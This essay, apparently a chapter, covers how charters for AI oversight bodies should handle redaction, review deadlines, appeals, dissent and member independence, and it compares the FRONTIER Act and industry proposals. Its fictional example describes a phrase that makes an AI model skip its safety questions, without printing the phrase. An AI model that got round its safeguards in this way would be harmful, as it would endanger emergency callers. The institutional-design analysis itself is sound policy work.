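A charter is the law, order or contract that sets up an advisory or oversight body. It can let someone remove dangerous details from a report without letting anyone block it. The drafter has to decide who can remove details, on what grounds and by when, and who settles disagreements. The members' seats and budget need protection too.

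### Who may remove words, and on what grounds?

A charter can assign the review for secrets to a security officer with no role in policy or publicity, as the Pentagon does in the first stage of clearing testimony. The appointing authority's own staff know the programme and already have security clearances, but a press officer who also checks for secrets will probably find more of them in a damaging report than in a flattering one. Even a security officer has a reason to cut too much, because a leak could end her career and an unnecessary cut has no consequences for her. In 1970 a Defense Department task force on secrecy, whose members included the nuclear physicist Edward Teller, estimated that the department could profitably reduce its classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent, according to *Toward an Open Advisory System*.

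The same chapter proposed that Congress create an independent board to rule on classification disputes, which legislators, journalists and citizens could use. President Nixon's 1972 order on classification sent disputes to a committee drawn from the agencies that classified the documents. One congressman called the order "a document written by classifiers for classifiers". Yet in 1973, after *The New York Times* appealed, the new system released the Gaither report, a 1957 study of American military preparedness. Even a reviewer only slightly removed from the original decision seems worth having. For AI, the hard part would be finding people who understand the models, hold clearances and do not work for a developer.

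Nixon's order also forbade officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment, and a charter can copy that ban. It can also list the permitted grounds for secrecy instead of using a phrase such as "strategic interests". A list still leaves room for argument, particularly over trade secrets. In the early 1970s the Food and Drug Administration closed committee meetings on the safety of particular drugs because trade secrets might come up, and the Atomic Energy Commission did the same for reactor safety systems. Primack and von Hippel thought the public interest in safety was too great to allow this. That view is too simple for AI, because a full account of how a safeguard fails can show people how to defeat it. A charter could let the reviewer remove the method of defeating a safeguard, but not the fact that testers defeated it or how often.

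Officials have also argued that secrecy protects the advisers themselves, but if that is its purpose, the advisers should be able to waive it. The concern has some basis, since physicists who advised the Pentagon during the Vietnam War received hate mail and threatening phone calls. But the members of the Gaither committee wanted to publish their report without its military secrets, and Kenneth Pitzer's panel on underground nuclear tests recommended releasing its report.

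### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

A review deadline works only if silence counts as consent, so that the body may publish after, say, 14 days. A slow reviewer could then let dangerous information be published. The body can reduce that risk by marking the passages it considers dangerous when it submits the text, and leaving them out if it gets no reply. Too short a deadline is also a problem, since a reviewer with two days to read 200 pages will strike whatever she is unsure about.

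The reviewer should give a written reason for each removal, because cutting a particular number is harder to justify than calling a whole chapter sensitive. But a full explanation can give the secret away, as METR found when it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions. The body can receive the full reason while the public sees only the category, such as "trade secret".

If disputes over what to withhold go to the minister who employs the reviewer, the executive regains its veto. Courts are independent but slow, and the public waited 29 months for the Garwin report even with a lawsuit. A retired judge with a security clearance could rule in a week, but the executive should not choose the judge alone. The undisputed parts of the report should be published in the meantime, so that officials cannot delay 100 pages by disputing one figure.

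Removals should also expire. Under Nixon's order, documents with the lowest classification were due for automatic release after six years. A phrase that defeats an AI model's safeguards may become harmless within weeks, once the developer fixes the fault.

### Publication and dissent

The body should publish reports on its own website. It can also announce each report's title on the day it adopts the text, so that outsiders know the report exists without learning any of the executive's secrets. This gives ministers less time to prepare a response before the public knows about the report, but sending them an advance copy partly makes up for that.

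*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many details about AI safety are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them, so the public cannot tell from published information alone whether a developer's claims are true. The unredacted text should therefore also go to someone outside the executive, such as a legislative committee with cleared staff. This increases the risk of a leak, but otherwise only the executive would know what the reviewer had removed.

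A rule that every report must be unanimous gives the most cautious member a veto, as on the National Academy's pesticide committee. Publishing every member's vote could encourage posturing, if Fehrler and Hughes's laboratory results carry over to real boards. A drafter can instead let any member attach a dissent, signed or unsigned. But an appointing authority might then appoint one or two loyal members and quote their dissents whenever the majority criticises it.

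### Members who speak and testify

The UK Principles provide a model for letting members speak as individuals with a disclaimer, but David Nutt's dismissal shows that a charter also needs to limit the removal of members. The right to speak should cover the body's published reports, which members are not supposed to discuss when speaking personally under the current British code.

If members could freely describe confidential passages, the security review would be pointless. But if they had to stay completely silent about them, an official could misrepresent the report, as John Foster did with the missile defence review in 1970. The charter could allow members to say that the reviewer removed a passage, and whether an official's account of the report is accurate, without revealing what the passage said.

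A charter can use the wording of the American bypass provisions for testimony. A company can promise in its contract not to sue an adviser who testifies voluntarily and reveals nothing confidential. Under either arrangement, the adviser can send the executive a copy of her statement for information.

### Terms and money

Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, removal only for cause, and funding that the company cannot take back. Staggering the terms prevents one minister or chief executive from choosing the whole body at once. Renewable terms give a member a reason to please the appointing authority as her term ends. A single long term removes that incentive, but the body then cannot keep its good members.

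Yoshino and Lemos use these standards to criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override its decisions. Outsiders cannot check whether the trustees have ever felt pressure.

In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* makes limits on removal unreliable for bodies inside the executive branch. A drafter can put the body in the legislative branch, or at least let any remaining member publish. Funding is easier to protect, because the executive cannot cut a budget set several years in advance in response to a recent report, although it can still retaliate when the next budget comes up.

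These protections do little if the executive appoints only people who agree with it. Keeping outspoken scientists off panels has a similar effect, according to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, because critics of a policy have to speak out to be heard and its supporters usually do not. The chapter suggested advertising a committee's task in magazines such as *Science* and asking readers for ideas, which would also show who was thinking about the question.

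### A model clause

The following clause is for a government council, but a company could adapt it.

1. The council alone decides the text of its reports. When it adopts a report, it publishes the title and sends the full text to the minister, the security reviewer and the responsible committee of parliament.
2. The council marks any passage that it thinks dangerous to publish. It may send that passage at once to anyone who can repair the fault.
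3. Within 14 days the reviewer may remove words that would help someone cause serious harm, or that reveal classified information, a trade secret or personal data. The reviewer may not remove a conclusion, a recommendation, or the existence or frequency of a fault. Embarrassment is never a ground.
4. The reviewer gives the council a written reason for each removal, and the published report shows its place and ground. A removal lapses after six months unless the reviewer gives a fresh reason.
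5. On the fifteenth day the council publishes the report on its own website without the removed words. If the reviewer has not replied, the council leaves out only the passages it marked.
6. The council may appeal to an arbiter whom parliament appoints, and who rules within seven days. At the reviewer's request, the arbiter may delay publication of a finding by up to 30 days if the finding itself would help someone cause serious harm.
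7. Any member may attach a dissent, speak in her own name and testify without approval, if she says that she does not speak for the council and does not reveal removed words.
8. Members serve a single five-year term, and only the arbiter may remove them, for misconduct or incapacity. The ministry pays the council's budget for each five years in advance.

### A warning passes through the clause

In its report, the fictional health ministry's council warns that the AI model misjudged 31 of 400 emergency calls and that a certain phrase makes the model skip its safety questions. The ministry plans to launch the model on 15 April.

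On 1 March, all eight members sign. The council marks the phrase as dangerous, sends it to the developer and announces the report's title. The ministry employee who wanted to soften the main sentence has no power to change it.

**9 March.** The reviewer removes the phrase, some accuracy scores that the developer supplied in confidence, and the number 31. She says she removed the number because the recordings contain personal data. She also asks the arbiter to delay the sentence revealing that the phrase exists, because pranksters might look for it.

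On 10 March, the council accepts the first two removals but appeals against the third, because a total does not identify any caller and the clause protects information about how often a fault occurs from removal.

On 16 March, the arbiter restores the number and delays the sentence about the phrase until the developer fixes the fault, or until 15 April at the latest. The council publishes the rest that day, with a labelled gap where the delayed sentence would be. Readers learn that the model misjudged 31 calls, that nine of those callers were having heart attacks, and that the council advises against the launch.

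On 28 March, the developer reports that the phrase no longer works, and the council publishes the delayed sentence. The phrase itself stays out until September, when the removal expires unless the reviewer renews it.

On 15 April, the minister can still launch the model, but the public has had the advice for a month, and parliament can ask why she rejected it.

If the reviewer had never replied, the council would have published the developer's accuracy scores on 16 March, because it had marked only the material it thought dangerous. The developer would have lost a secret because of an official's delay. A drafter who thinks this unfair could require the council to mark confidential material too, but developers could then press it to mark more.

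The clause also needs a legal basis that the minister cannot change alone. If it were only a ministerial order, she could withdraw it on 2 March.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The most detailed proposal in Congress would give outside verifiers strong access but little control over publication. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

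The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether the safety plan was good enough.

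| Report | Who receives it first? | Must the developer publish it? | Who can challenge the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | The developer | Yes, redacted, within 30 days | The bill sets out no procedure |
| Verifier's regular report, at least every six months | The Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously | Yes, redacted, within 30 days | Federal and participating state officials, through the Under Secretary |
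| Verifier's urgent report, within seven days of finding that earlier assurances no longer hold | The Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously | No | Not applicable |
| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk, within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce | No | Not applicable |

Delivering the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from quietly negotiating changes before the government sees a finding. The verifier must also describe any limits on its access and certify that the report omits nothing material. Officials can ask for the unredacted text.

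Under the bill, the developer makes the redactions itself and publishes the result with its own summary of the findings. In verifiers' reports, it may redact only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect one of six listed interests, and it must publicly describe and justify the redactions. The "reasonably necessary" limit does not apply to the annual audits. In both, one ground for redaction is protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are what the verifier assesses. A developer could argue that a report on a failing safeguard describes such a mechanism. The bill would be safer if it said, as the model clause does, that nobody may redact the fact that a fault exists.

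Neither the verifier nor the public can appeal a redaction. If officials dispute one, the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private. A developer would have reason to obey the ruling, because an excessive redaction would probably violate the duty to publish, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill does not require public versions of urgent reports. If a verifier discovered in March that a model's safeguards no longer worked, the government and the developer would know within a week, but the public might not find out until the next regular report, up to seven months later. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests to federal agencies. However, state attorneys general who opt in would also receive the urgent reports and referrals. Most are elected and none answers to the president, so an administration could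 not be sure of keeping a warning secret.

The bill protects verifiers' independence from the industry much more carefully than their independence from the executive. It requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", but contains no provision on independence from the government. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who issues and revokes licences with advice from expert panels. A verifier whose findings embarrassed the administration would have reason to fear losing its licence, as CAISI's directors had reason to fear losing their jobs.

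Under one licensing rule, a verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This makes silence risky for the verifier, although it may also encourage long lists of defensive warnings.

The audit provisions do not give a verifier's staff a right to speak or testify. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. That section does not appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the later bill. Congress may return to the idea. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that supermajorities would support whistleblower protection and compulsory reports of AI incidents to Congress.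 Supermajorities could override a veto by President Trump.

### What AI companies have proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison supports deep access but not publication, because American bank examiners keep their findings confidential and banks may not disclose their own ratings. Amodei's separate promise that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control therefore matters more than the precedent.

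In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would also test models, and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. A legal duty to give evaluators access would be a large improvement on voluntary access, since a company could not end it after a bad report. But The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asked how companies would select the evaluators. Anthropic currently selects its own, and a company that does so can decline to rehire a harsh one.

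The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, dealt mainly with who could stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Secretary would have had to prove an imminent risk to a federal judge, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and show that no milder measure would work. Wiblin objected in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the judge would owe the regulator no deference and that the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred states from requiring independent evaluations or incident reports. The government would thus have needed strong evidence while losing some of the laws that produce it. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite some of the wording on state law. Without licensing, the executive could not have threatened to revoke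 an evaluator's licence, but nobody would have checked whether the evaluator was independent of the developer.

On 29 September, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives signed a commitment with President Trump to use outside auditors and have problems reported to an independent committee of directors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Such a committee can learn of a problem without the public hearing about it. Lawfare has argued that oversight committees do not work if they operate only at board level, and suggested protecting safety staff lower in the company from removal.

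### A commission and a board

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to create a temporary bipartisan commission that would produce its first report within six months. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of companies, including AI developers. It would consider what the government should do, what developers should be accountable for, how information should reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird used to run the Markle Foundation, whose task force on sharing intelligence influenced the commission on the September 11 attacks.

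A commission that Congress appointed would be well placed to publish over a president's objection. The September 11 commission is a slightly less independent model than it sounds, since the president chose its chair and congressional leaders chose the other nine members. The larger weakness of Baird's plan is that legislators and developers would have to agree on a text about their own responsibilities, so the charter should protect dissents. The commission would also be temporary, so it could not keep testing models. Baird would not make Congress wait for it before requiring embedded reviewers.

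Meta's Oversight Board, whose members have extensive experience of independence from a company, published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) on 1 October as an open letter to the people building AI. Yoshino and Lemos had already proposed a design in July. They want a body that can bind the company on some questions, controls its own membership and applies standards that the company cannot change for convenience. The company would have to respond publicly even to the body's non-binding recommendations.

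Suzanne Nossel, another member, published an essay in September called "Tying Tech to the Mast", listed in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*. The title recalls Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company that irrevocably places money in a trust likewise gives up a power before it is tempted to use it. According to Yoshino and Lemos, Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude because it has no means of enforcement and does not recognise users' rights.

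The Oversight Board's members are recommending a version of their own institution, and Julie Owono, writing in Just Security in March, listed the Board's origin in the company among its flaws. Their experience also covers less of the secrecy problem than it seems, because the Board mostly rules on posts that people have already seen and can explain a decision without revealing much. An AI board would have to explain its view of a model that nobody outside the company had used, so it would need the rules on redaction, deadlines and appeals that matter less to the Oversight Board.

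### Do verifiers depend on the companies that pay them?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer hires and pays its verifier. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this is a conflict of interest. The bill bars developers from linking an annual auditor's pay to the audit's results, and bars either party from holding a financial interest in the other. For licensed verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Neither approach removes the main temptation, which is to please the client in order to keep it. Few companies would be large enough to need a licensed verifier, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income.

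LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would lose its own money, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But an insurer has no duty to tell the public what it found, and may prefer to keep the information from competitors. Because it cannot pay out more than its capital, it also has little reason to care how far the damage from a disaster might exceed that amount. If the law made premiums public, a sharp rise would at least warn people of danger, and developers could not redact it.

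Lawfare also mentions government funding, but that would make verifiers depend on the executive instead. It may be better to fund them through a fee on developers, fixed by law, and to use a lottery to match each developer to a licensed verifier for several years. Congress could build on the registration fee that the FRONTIER Act already charges developers. The lottery would prevent developers from choosing lenient verifiers and officials from punishing strict ones by sending their clients elsewhere.

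Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raises a different objection, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote in September added that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Freedom to publish does not solve either problem. A verifier can report freely on everything it examined and still leave out discrimination if the law did not require it to examine that.

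### Should unelected experts decide what is safe enough?

Voters cannot remove a verifier or a professor, so some people will object to giving either one power over policy. Freedman's answer is to have technical bodies measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and to have elected institutions decide how much danger to accept and what to do about it. He argues that private verifiers, like financial auditors, would only measure and assess, and so would not exercise government power. He wants Congress, the states and the public to share the findings, so that no administration can make "an inconvenient truth disappear simply by looking away". He admits that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act and says it accepts no corporate donations.

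The model clause fits this division by letting a council say that a ministry should not use a system while leaving the decision to the minister. A published warning puts pressure on the minister, but so does a newspaper article, and she can publish her reasons for disagreeing.

The FRONTIER Act divides the work less cleanly. Only the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president, can order a developer to stop. But the verifier has to judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might find a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model helps someone kill thousands of people, and also expect the model to speed up cancer research. Testing cannot determine whether that benefit is worth the risk. Congress could keep this judgement political by setting a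 limit itself, such as a maximum probability of a certain number of deaths, and asking verifiers only whether a model stays below it. Verifiers would still disagree about the probability, and their reports should show by how much.
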